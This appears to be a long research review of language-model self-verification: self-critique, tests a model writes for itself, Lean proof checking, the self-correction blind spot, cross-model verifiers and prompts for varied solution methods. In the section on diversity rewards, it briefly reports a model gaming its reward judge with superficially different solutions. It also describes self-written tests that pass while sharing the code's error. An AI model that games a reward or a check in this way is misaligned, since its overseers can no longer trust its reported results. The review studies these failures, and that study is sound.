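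Suppose the solver adds 25% to $19.50 instead and answers $24.38. A computer running the program would get about $18.28 and report a failure. A model "running" the program has to predict each line of the output. It may subtract correctly, or it may write $19.50 because a correct answer would produce that figure. Only the computer's result is outside evidence, even though the program is the same in both cases.

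A program that a model only simulates can include checks that a computer couldn't run. One of *ProgCo*'s examples checks that a text is all in lowercase and that it "is structured as a letter". A computer can test the first condition exactly, but the second calls a function that nobody has written, so the model uses its own judgment.

The model could also hand difficult numerical operations to real Python. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on MATH and on IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit.

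| Test | First answer | After checks the model simulated | After checks with some real Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.0% | 87.8% | 91.3% |
| MATH | 77.2% | 80.0% | 81.2% |

Real execution helped more on IFEval, probably because code counts words exactly, which models do badly. On MATH, more of the gain came from the simulated program, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only outside evidence is worth having. But the simulated check also changed the method, because it worked backwards from the answer and the model wrote it without seeing that answer.

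### How a proof checker tests each step

Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. A proof covers every case, but a reader may miss a bad step in it. Proof checkers such as Lean remove that risk by checking each step against a fixed set of rules.

*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, uses as an example the theorem that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for any nonnegative numbers a and b. A Lean file lists the variables, the two assumptions a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, the conclusion and then the proof. An ordinary proof might start from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, expand the left side to a − 2√(ab) + b, and rearrange. In Lean, each of these steps must apply a rule or an earlier theorem whose conditions the proof has met. For example, replacing (√a)² with a requires a ≥ 0. If the proof doesn't supply that assumption, Lean rejects the step, even if the author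 was sure of it.

The core program that does this checking, called the kernel, compares the form of each step with the rules. It does not assess whether the theorem is likely to be true, so a model can write the whole proof without weakening the check. Lean accepts a file with the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, though it gives a warning, so a reader must make sure that none remain. The result also holds only relative to the axioms and assumptions in the file, as Lee (2026) points out in *(auto)formalization, but why*.

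OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that went through this process. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026, a system of AI agents proved that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The proof requires several quantities to grow very large but cancel precisely, and a reader could overlook a mistake there.

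The agents found the proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one behind the agents, then spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Whether Lean accepted the proof did not depend on either model's confidence in it.

### When the solver writes the test

A program can pass a test because both contain the same mistake. Suppose a model writes a function to calculate the average speed of a trip that covers equal distances at 30 and 60 km/h. If the function simply averages the two speeds, the model may also write a test that expects 45 km/h, although the correct answer is 40. The test then passes, which shows only that the function and the test match. *Talk Less, Verify More* (2026) counts a database query as faulty if it runs without error but doesn't answer the user's question, and a successful run can't reveal that fault.

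*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) compared tests from the benchmark with tests the model wrote. Models solved significantly more problems as they revised with the benchmark's tests, but struggled even on basic problems when they used their own.

In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on 182 programming contest problems. In the ConTested procedure, the same model wrote the tests and revised the code. They classify TextGrad as relying on a language model's judgment for feedback. Their own procedure, ExeCRE, tries to filter out bad tests.

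| Model | One attempt | ConTested | TextGrad | ExeCRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 55.6% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.5% | 43.6% | 52.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.4% | 16.2% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 7.7% | 19.4% | 21.0% |

Every model did worse when it revised against its own tests than when it made a single attempt. The original version of ConTested could call on stronger models or people, but these scores were obtained without that help. TextGrad's gains also suggest that a model's judgment can guide revision better than a bad test, although the revision procedures ran for 20 rounds and the baseline had one attempt.

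ExeCRE asks the model for ten simple, slow programs that solve each problem by brute force, such as trying every possibility. These are often easier to get right than fast ones. A computer runs all ten on 300 random inputs and records whether each program's output matches the most common one. A statistical method then estimates how reliable each program is:

α = p₁π₁ + p₀π₀

Here p₁ is the estimated share of inputs on which the majority is reliable, and π₁ is how often the program agrees with the majority on those inputs. The other two terms cover inputs on which the minority is reliable, and π₀ is how often the program disagrees with the majority on them. If p₁ is 0.9, π₁ is 0.95 and π₀ is 0.6, the program scores 0.855 + 0.06 = 0.915. The highest-scoring program's outputs on small inputs become the tests. If no program scores high enough, the model uses only the examples published with the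 problem.

For GPT-5.2, feedback wrongly faulted correct code an average of 14.0 times, down from 113.2 with an earlier procedure. But the method assumes that the programs' mistakes are otherwise unrelated. If all ten programs are based on the same misreading of the question, they will agree on every input, and the wrong tests will look reliable.

Formal proofs have the same weakness when someone translates the theorem into Lean. Suppose the translator adds the assumption that a = b to the theorem about √(ab). The conclusion then becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, calls such a theorem "true and off target".

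The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two state that flows always stay smooth, and two state that they can break down. OpenAI's proof establishes the two breakdown versions, which allow an outside force. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the official wording, or whether the result would also hold without the force.

A formal proof may also cover only part of what a paper states. In December 2026, OpenAI used a counterexample to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of that one counterexample, but the accompanying papers state that infinitely many exist.

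### Separate tests and questions without one

Defenders of outside evidence can reply that the solver doesn't have to write its own test. On Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, reviewers examine each problem statement before it enters the benchmark, and software then verifies the solutions. Checking a translation also requires much less reading than checking a proof. Liehr and colleagues trained themselves by asking a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and trying to spot the faithful one. They found that learning to read statements takes far less time than learning to write proofs.

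Outside checks also cover a growing share of mathematics. Lee recalls that a team took from December 2020 to July 2022 to formalize one difficult theorem by Peter Scholze. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators used AI to formalize one of his own papers, 145 pages long, in about 36 hours, producing 270,000 lines of code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Earlier attempts were less reliable; a Meta paper from May 2026 that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks contained many errors.

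These advances don't help with questions that can't be stated formally or tested decisively. No program can establish which cause of a war mattered most, or whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. Retrieval can help with more questions, but a document may be wrong, and the model chooses what to search for and how to interpret what it finds. If its first answer is wrong, a search for supporting evidence may find a page that makes the same mistake.

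For such questions, a defender of the strict view would treat the model's second verdict as another opinion and give it no weight as a check. That rule would guard against accepting wrong answers, but it would also rule out some internal checks that work, such as those on Stav and colleagues' logic formulas.

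## Whether errors persist because of the earlier answer or because of the model

A model that averages 30 and 60 km/h to get 45 km/h may then approve that answer because having 45 in its context biases it towards 45. Or it may tend to average the speeds in any question like this one, and would accept 45 no matter who proposed it. If the earlier answer causes the error to persist, a fresh context should help. If the model causes it, the check needs a different method, a different model or outside evidence.

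Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by varying who appears to have written the error, how much of the earlier reasoning stays in the context, whether the checker is given the answer, and which model does the checking.

### Changing the apparent author

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model wrote a new reply. For example, one question asked for 1 + 1 and came with the answer 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but stopped without comment when the 3 was in its own reply.

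Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The models were given 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school word problems into which GPT-4.1 had written an error, and 448 harder mathematics problems with actual errors by language models. The table shows how often, on average, the models then reached the right answer.

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | School word problems | Harder problems |
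|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with it in the user's message)

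A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The models could clearly fix many of these errors, since they did so when the errors came from the user. Leaving the errors uncorrected in their own replies doesn't show that they judged the answers to be correct. "The answer is 3" is a complete reply, so a model is most likely to stop there, and it may do so without checking the answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who appears to have made the error from the effect of where the error appears in the conversation.

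This limits how far the 64.5% figure applies to the usual loop of solving, critiquing and revising. In that loop, the user asks for a critique and the model starts a new reply, so it has to write something about its answer. The blind spot mainly concerns errors that a model might correct unprompted, partway through a reply.

### Why adding "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. This fits the idea that the models had simply stopped. A reply that ends in "Wait" is incomplete, and the text that usually follows the word reconsiders what came before.

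Training data may explain why the models so rarely write such a word. Tsui counted words like "wait," "but" and "however" in the example replies that developers use for training. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of the reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the word problems, it recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own replies, up from 1.9%. Because the blind spot compares how well a model corrects its own errors and users' errors, a small part of the reduction came from the model becoming worse at correcting users' errors on two of the three tests.

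Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Qwen3-32B can run with long reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies, averaged over the three tests. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning reasoning on raised it to 89.4%. The model could therefore fix most of the errors, but with reasoning off it rarely did so unless "Wait" was added.

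The apparent author of an error seems to have its own effect on whether a model corrects it. Tsui recorded the internal states of two models as they read each error, once as the user's and once as the model's own, and took the average difference. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's state towards the one for a user's error raised its recovery rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the state in that direction, so it probably works in another way.

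Every answer in these tests was wrong, so they don't show how often "Wait" would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The errors were also planted. A model that knows that 1 + 1 is 2 can easily correct an inserted 3, but it may have much more trouble with an error that comes from its own misunderstanding.

Tsui tested this by showing three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters their own real errors, presented as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. When Tsui left out the hardest olympiad problems from one test, the rates rose to 10.5% to 12.5%. Any second attempt may have fixed some of the corrected errors, whoever appeared to have written them. "Wait" also seems to help much less with real errors, since on its own it fixed only a minority of them in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

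### A theoretical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the blind spot mathematically. They start with how a small disturbance in the model's internal state passes from one step of writing to the next. If Jₜ describes the effect of step t, the effect of T steps together is the product

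F = J₁J₂ … J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, indicates whether a disturbance grows or dies away when F acts on it again and again. It grows if ρ is above 1 and dies away if ρ is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error then never fades and the model comes to treat it as normal. They also give a condition for a word like "Wait" to work. If κ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the word disturbs the model's state, the condition is

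κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

This condition fails in the cases it should explain. When there is a blind spot, ρ is at least 1, so the right-hand side is zero or negative. With ρ = 1.5, it is −0.2, and every word satisfies the condition, even one with no effect on the model. Yet Tsui found that "But" works less well than "Wait" and that neither corrects every error. The proof also has a gap. It derives the condition with the inequality pointing the other way, then reverses it on the grounds that the word must overcome the worst case.

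The proof's account of authorship also assumes the difference it is meant to explain. It treats an error in the model's reply as a disturbance that spreads, and an error in the user's message as fixed text that the model can inspect. But once the model has written a wrong word, that word is also fixed text in its context. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions came close to measured blind spots, but a good fit wouldn't fix either flawed step in the proof.

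### Removing the earlier reasoning

A model's earlier reasoning might bias it even after it notices a problem. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) tested this with rebus puzzles, pictures that stand for a word or phrase. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E give "M, A in E," or Maine.

They ran two models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, on 400 puzzles and looked for the first point where a model had settled on an answer and then noticed that something conflicted with it. They stopped the model there, before it could repair anything, and had it continue in two ways. In one, it kept all its earlier reasoning. In the other, it saw only the puzzle, the instructions and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

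| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the same wrong answer | Fixed a wrong answer | Spoiled a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Kept | 34 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Removed | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 4 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Kept | 21 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Removed | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 9 of 31 |

Removing the earlier reasoning made both models much more likely to drop a wrong answer. It didn't help them much in finding the right one, and the small increases in corrections could be due to chance. Without its earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus dropped 45 of its 60 wrong answers but replaced only 11 of them with the right answer. Both models also changed more right answers to wrong ones. Across all the puzzles in the table, Qwen 3.7 Plus ended with 29 right answers out of 82 instead of 27, and Qwen 3.8 Max with 29 out of 75 instead of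 32.

The earlier reasoning makes a model more likely to keep its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Removing that reasoning seems to help most when the model can find the right answer but hasn't yet considered it. In a further test, each model made three separate attempts from the same point and then chose among them. For Qwen 3.7 Plus, removing the reasoning raised the number of puzzles with at least one right attempt from 8 to 16 out of 60, but the model chose the right answer in only 10 of those 16. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the number of puzzles with at least one right attempt stayed at 9 out of 44.

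The experiment is small, and both models come from one family. Removing the reasoning also shortened the text, and the shorter length may itself have affected the results. Because the models had already noticed a conflict, the results are about repairing errors, not detecting them.

### Checking in a fresh context

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an audit called VeriMap to test how well models check their own answers. Six models that read both images and text answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and had to label the answer correct or incorrect.

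On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The published accuracies imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right ones, so a model's acceptance of an answer was very weak evidence that it was right.

One possible reason is that the models tend to agree with whatever answer they see. Jin and colleagues took 68 yes-or-no questions for which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted an answer and showed it the opposite answer. For 63 of them, it accepted the opposite answer too.

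A general tendency to accept answers can't be the whole explanation, however. Jin and colleagues collected 122,364 judgments by having each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. They then estimated how much more likely each model was to accept its own errors, after adjusting for how often it accepted answers in general and how convincing its errors were to other models.

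They express the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a model accepts its own error divided by the odds that it accepts another model's. The six ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B, all clearly above 1. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at a ratio of 2.32 and about 90% at 8.53.

These models couldn't remember writing the answers, since each judgment took place in a new conversation. They might have recognised their own style, but they were told to answer concisely, and short answers show little style. It seems more likely that a model that misread an image the first time misreads it the same way again, so the earlier answer matches its new reading.

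Jin and colleagues also asked whether the models just prefer their own answers, right or wrong. In a balanced set of 1,200 answers, models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right ones. The extra preference for errors came largely from Gemma-4, and for three of the six models it was close to zero or negative. The general preference for their own answers also fits the idea that a model checks an answer by solving the question again. It would then agree with its own answers, right or wrong, because it can't identify its mistakes.

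### Hiding the answer as well

If seeing the earlier answer biases the checker, hiding it should help. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same models answer the questions again in a fresh context, without the earlier answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Under a stricter count that also checked whether the new answers were right, 8.3% were correct, 75.7% made the same or a compatible error, and 16.0% were wrong in another way or unclear.

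On the yes-or-no questions, a model that guessed again at random would correct half of its errors, because a wrong answer has only one alternative. The models corrected 13.9%. In most of the other cases they must have repeated the wrong answer, although nothing in their context would have biased them towards it.

The models also had trouble using the images. When Jin and colleagues swapped each image for the most similar one they could find, the models still accepted 784 of the 1,055 wrong answers they had accepted before, and 970 of the 1,218 right ones. A very similar image may show the same condition, so it is reasonable for the models to accept some of the same answers. But on another set of questions, marking the relevant part of the image didn't clearly help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

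The models in VeriMap are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a verdict before an explanation, so a model that did not reason before replying had to judge the answer before writing anything about it. Medical images are also unusually difficult. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on them than on general images. The 71.0% is therefore probably much higher than the rate for strong models on ordinary questions.

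### MirageCheck

Since hiding the answer mostly reproduced the error, Jin and colleagues designed a check that asks a smaller question. MirageCheck applies only to answers that the model has already accepted, and the same model carries out every step:

1. The model answers the original question again in a fresh context, without seeing its first answer. The new answer serves as a rival.
2. In the contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question about what in the image would tell them apart.
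3. In the measure step, it sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In the bind step, it sees the recorded observation and the two answers, in random order and without labels, and picks the answer that the observation supports. If it picks the first answer, the acceptance stands. Otherwise the model withdraws it.

Suppose the first answer places fluid in the left lung and the rival answer places it in the right. The contrast step might then produce the question of which side the fluid is on. The rival answer only determines what the model looks for and doesn't count as a second vote.

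MirageCheck reduced false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that the models accepted, from 71.0% to 44.8%, averaged over the six models. By the same averages, the share of right answers they accepted also fell, from about 81% to 64%. Another set of averages in the paper puts the final false acceptance rate at 39.5%. Depending on the set of averages, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by 14.6 or 19.4 points more than the best competing method. On MedXpert-QA, the hardest of the five datasets to judge, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than an ordinary check.

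Comparison with a simpler procedure shows how much of MirageCheck's gain comes from the targeted question. On one dataset, Jin and colleagues had a second answer produced without sight of the first, and withdrew an acceptance whenever the two disagreed. This reduced false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck reduced it to 40.3%. But MirageCheck also rejected 31.4% of right answers, compared with 18.7% for the simpler procedure and 14.8% for an ordinary check.

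Another test measured how much the answers bias the model. When the model could see both answers as it examined the image, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points. When it knew which answer was the original as it made its final choice, the rise was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Only 361 cases reached the altered steps, so the effect on those cases was larger than these averages, but it's still small compared with the false acceptance rate of more than 50% on the same questions.

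Catching more errors did not necessarily lead to correcting them. In a five-round loop of answering, checking and revising, ordinary checks lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, accuracy ended at 41.3%, so the method prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting accuracy. It took about nine model calls per question.

### Changing the checker

Another way to test how much the model contributes to persistent errors is to have models from other families check its answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, Sudoku, logic formulas and factual questions. The checker reasoned about a question and an answer before giving a verdict. The answer came from the checker itself, another model in its family or a model from a different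 family. Lu and colleagues counted a base model and its further-trained version as separate families.

They measure the value of a checker by its verifier gain:

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the checker accepts 540 of the right answers and 120 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 540/660, or 81.8%, which is a gain of 21.8 points over the solver's accuracy of 60%. If the checker accepts 280 of the wrong answers instead, precision falls to 65.9% and the gain to 5.9 points. The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this estimate with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, and found that it predicted the real improvement well.

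On the same measure, a solver that is right 41% of the time would gain only about three points from an ordinary check and about nine from MirageCheck, assuming VeriMap's average rates.

Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, a little larger when they checked models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their usual solutions were more similar to the solver's, as measured by a program that compares the meaning of texts.

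Part of this pattern may come from the solvers rather than from bias in the checkers. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points by checking itself, but its checking can add up to 50 points to the accuracy of a weaker model that is right half the time, and the weaker model's errors are probably easier to spot. Strong models also tend to write similar solutions because many of those solutions are correct, so similarity partly reflects accuracy. VeriMap's odds ratios are better evidence that models have particular trouble with their own errors, since Jin and colleagues accounted for how convincing each model's errors were. The two projects' results are consistent, though their tasks were very different.

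Reasoning models gained least from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers and catches half of them as it writes, only the 100 errors it missed remain for a second check, which is likely to catch far fewer than the first.

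This would also explain why reasoning models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests but gained little from a separate check in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning would let them fix the errors they can recognise, including planted ones, before they finish. The evidence is indirect, though, because Lu and colleagues counted phrases rather than successful corrections, and Kang and colleagues found that most checks of this kind merely confirm an answer. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also differ from the older families in many other ways.

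### How much each explanation accounts for

Errors that a model can easily recognise persist mostly because of the earlier answer, at least in models that don't reason at length. The models Tsui tested recovered from 88.1% of errors in word problems when the user had written the errors, but from 18.3% when the errors were in the models' own replies. Much of that gap seems to come from the models ending their replies too soon, and a second prompt, the word "Wait" or reasoning training can remove most of it.

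For errors that models make themselves, the earlier answer accounts for much less. Models fixed 4.3% to 10.8% of real errors when these were presented as a user's. Removing the earlier reasoning let one model correct another 8% of its wrong answers and the other model another 5%. When the earlier answer was completely hidden, models gave a correct new answer in 8.3% of cases. These experiments used different tasks and measured slightly different things, but in each, removing the earlier answer's influence fixed roughly one error in ten or fewer. Tao and colleagues' comparison of revising with answering afresh on MalAlgoQA suggests the same.

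The earlier answer has more influence over which wrong answer a model gives than over whether it gives a wrong one. Guo and colleagues' models usually moved to a different wrong answer once their earlier reasoning was removed, while Jin and colleagues' models mostly returned to the same one. In both cases, the models failed mainly because they couldn't find the right answer, whether or not they could see their earlier work.

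The one-in-ten estimate comes mainly from small models, medical images and picture puzzles. It could be too low for long mathematical problems, where more errors are slips that a model wouldn't repeat in a new attempt. A fresh context is still worth using, because it takes little extra effort and can keep a model from accepting some wrong answers. For most of the remaining errors, a checker from another model family looks more promising, although different families also share some mistakes.

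## Whether asking for another method changes the reasoning and improves the answer

Suppose a model wrongly averages 30 and 60 km/h to get 45, and the user asks it to check the answer by another method. The model might reply that the midpoint between 30 and 60 is 45, which repeats the same calculation and mistake in different words. A fair assessment of such requests must establish whether the reasoning changes and, if so, whether the change helps more than the same effort spent another way.

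### Telling a new approach from new wording

*Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a competition problem about how many different towers eight cubes high a child can build from two red cubes, three blue and four green, leaving one cube out. One solution counts by cases, adding the 280 towers that leave out a red cube, the 420 that leave out a blue and the 560 that leave out a green to get 1,260. Another puts the spare cube on top, which turns each tower into exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!), also 1,260.

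The first two solutions are clearly different approaches. GPT-5.4 offered a third, which starts from all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracts those that use too many of one colour. The coders classed it as the same approach as the count by cases, but the two share hardly any intermediate numbers, so an arithmetic slip in one would be unlikely to recur in the other.

In some fields, people also find it hard to judge whether two solutions use different approaches. Annotators applying Lee and colleagues' definition of a different approach agreed on 91% of the pairs in algebra, but on only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

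Automatic measures of variety do worse, because they mostly measure differences in wording. A common one counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two solutions don't share. Another turns each solution into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. Lee and colleagues found that solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions, even when their approaches differ, and this shared text hides the difference. They also found that small changes of notation could make solutions with the same approach look less alike than solutions with different approaches.

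Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, had a similar problem with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They drew 512 solutions per puzzle from Qwen3-8B and tested whether solutions of the same type had more similar embeddings than solutions of different types. This was true 57% of the time for embeddings of the whole text, where chance would give 50%, and 95% of the time for embeddings of the final answer alone. However, the answer in this game is an expression such as 7 × 5 − 10 − 1, which shows the method. In the cube problem, every sound method ends in 1,260, so comparing answers would not distinguish one sound method from another.

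Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 read the solutions and group them by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs and disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 5 also matched 85%, but disagreed on 7 of the 64. This accuracy is enough to compare averages over many problems, but not to settle a single doubtful case.

### How few approaches a model uses unprompted

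A model that answers the same question many times usually stays with a few ideas. *GUIDEDSAMPLING* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) drew 100 programs from Llama-3.2-3B for each HumanEval task. For more than a third of the tasks, all 100 programs used the same idea.

Handa and colleagues also sampled 1,000 solutions to a problem that asks for the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). Of these, 892 used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and the researchers blame overuse of this theorem for the wrong answers. But the theorem does solve the problem. It gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|x| and y⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|y|, so the denominator is at least 4(x − y) and the fraction is at most 1/4, which it reaches at x = 1 and y = −1. The model must have applied a sound method badly. In such a case, it could correct its answer either by applying the same method more carefully or by changing methods.

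Reinforcement learning, which produces reasoning models, seems to narrow the range further. Lee and colleagues measured this by the number of approaches to expect among N correct solutions. If a model has written M correct solutions and nᵢ of them use approach i, the estimate is

Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N)/C(M, N)]

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N solutions out of M. Each term is the chance that approach i turns up at least once. Suppose 60 of 64 correct solutions use one approach and four use another. A draw of 16 is certain to include the first and has a 69% chance of including the second, so the estimate is 1.69.

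The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. One version was rewarded only for right answers. Three others were also rewarded for variety, measured by embeddings, wording or equations. The table gives each model's accuracy on olympiad problems and the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem from a separate set of 150.

| Training | 3B model: accuracy | 3B model: approaches | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: approaches |
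|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| Right answers only | 27.8% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| Plus varied embeddings | 26.5% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 1.51 |
| Plus varied wording | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 1.52 |
| Plus varied equations | 29.3% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 1.57 |

Every kind of training reduced the number of approaches, and the rewards for variety did not reliably prevent this. When the reward for varied wording did increase the variety of the text, about 81% of the increase came from differences between solutions that used the same approach. The loss of variety also came with much higher accuracy, so it isn't necessarily bad for someone who needs one answer, but it matters more to someone who hopes a second attempt will use a different approach.

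Lee and colleagues then tried rewarding the model directly for using different approaches. The 3B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a second model, Qwen3.5-35B, grouped the correct ones by approach. Each solution in a group of n earned a bonus of 1/√n, so eight correct solutions with one approach would earn about 2.8 in total, while two groups of four would earn 4.

By the count of GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training, the number of approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.43, lower than after ordinary training. By the count of the judge that gave the rewards, it fell less, from 2.03 to 1.66. GPT-5.2's count was therefore the higher of the two before training and the lower afterwards. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only its own judge would count as different approaches. That is plausible, but the model gained very little by it, since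 the same judge's count after ordinary training was 1.70. DiScO's reward, which counts marked transitions and candidate answers, leaves even more room for superficial variety.

### What happens when the prompt asks for several strategies

Stronger models change their approach when asked to. Yang and colleagues gave four of them 80 American competition problems, once asking for a solution and once asking for several different strategies. In the second prompt, they explained that changing the algebra or the order of steps wouldn't count as a different strategy. Two models then compared the results with 217 strategies from an online community of problem solvers, and people settled the disagreements.

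| Model | Right with one solution | Right with several strategies | Distinct valid strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77 of 80 | 78 of 80 | 151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 184 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 of 80 | 69 of 80 | 110 |

The models found between 1.4 and 2.3 valid strategies per problem, compared with 2.7 in the human collection, which is a demanding standard for a single reply because it pools the work of many people. Together, the models found 50 strategies that weren't in that collection. Repeating the request on 20 of the problems added fewer strategies each time, raising the four models' combined total from 144 to 167 and then to 177.

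Asking for several strategies barely changed accuracy for three of the models, but Claude's fell from 95.0% to 86.2%. Claude solved eight problems only with the first prompt, four of them in geometry, and one only with the second. A split this uneven would rarely arise by chance in one model (p = 0.039), but it is less surprising as the largest difference among four models. Yang and colleagues left most settings at each provider's defaults and didn't match the token budgets, so Claude may have had fewer tokens for each solution.

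The scoring favours the second prompt because a problem counts as solved if any strategy reaches the right answer. But a user who gets two different answers still has to choose between them.

GuidedSampling, a procedure from Handa and colleagues, separates choosing a method from solving the problem. The model first names ideas one at a time, while seeing the ideas it has already named. The procedure then divides 100 solutions equally among the ideas, so naming more ideas leaves fewer attempts at each. As the number of ideas increases, accuracy usually rises and then falls.

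They also prove a condition for the procedure to work. Let s be the chance that an ordinary attempt is right, p the chance that the model names a relevant idea, and k the factor by which a relevant idea raises s. If irrelevant ideas never lead to a right answer, a guided attempt succeeds with probability pks, so the procedure helps only when

pk > 1

If a relevant idea triples the chance of success but the model finds one only 30% of the time, pk is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and the guided attempts do worse. This condition concerns how much a good hint helps a single attempt. It would still hold if the model named the same good idea every time, so it doesn't show that variety helps.

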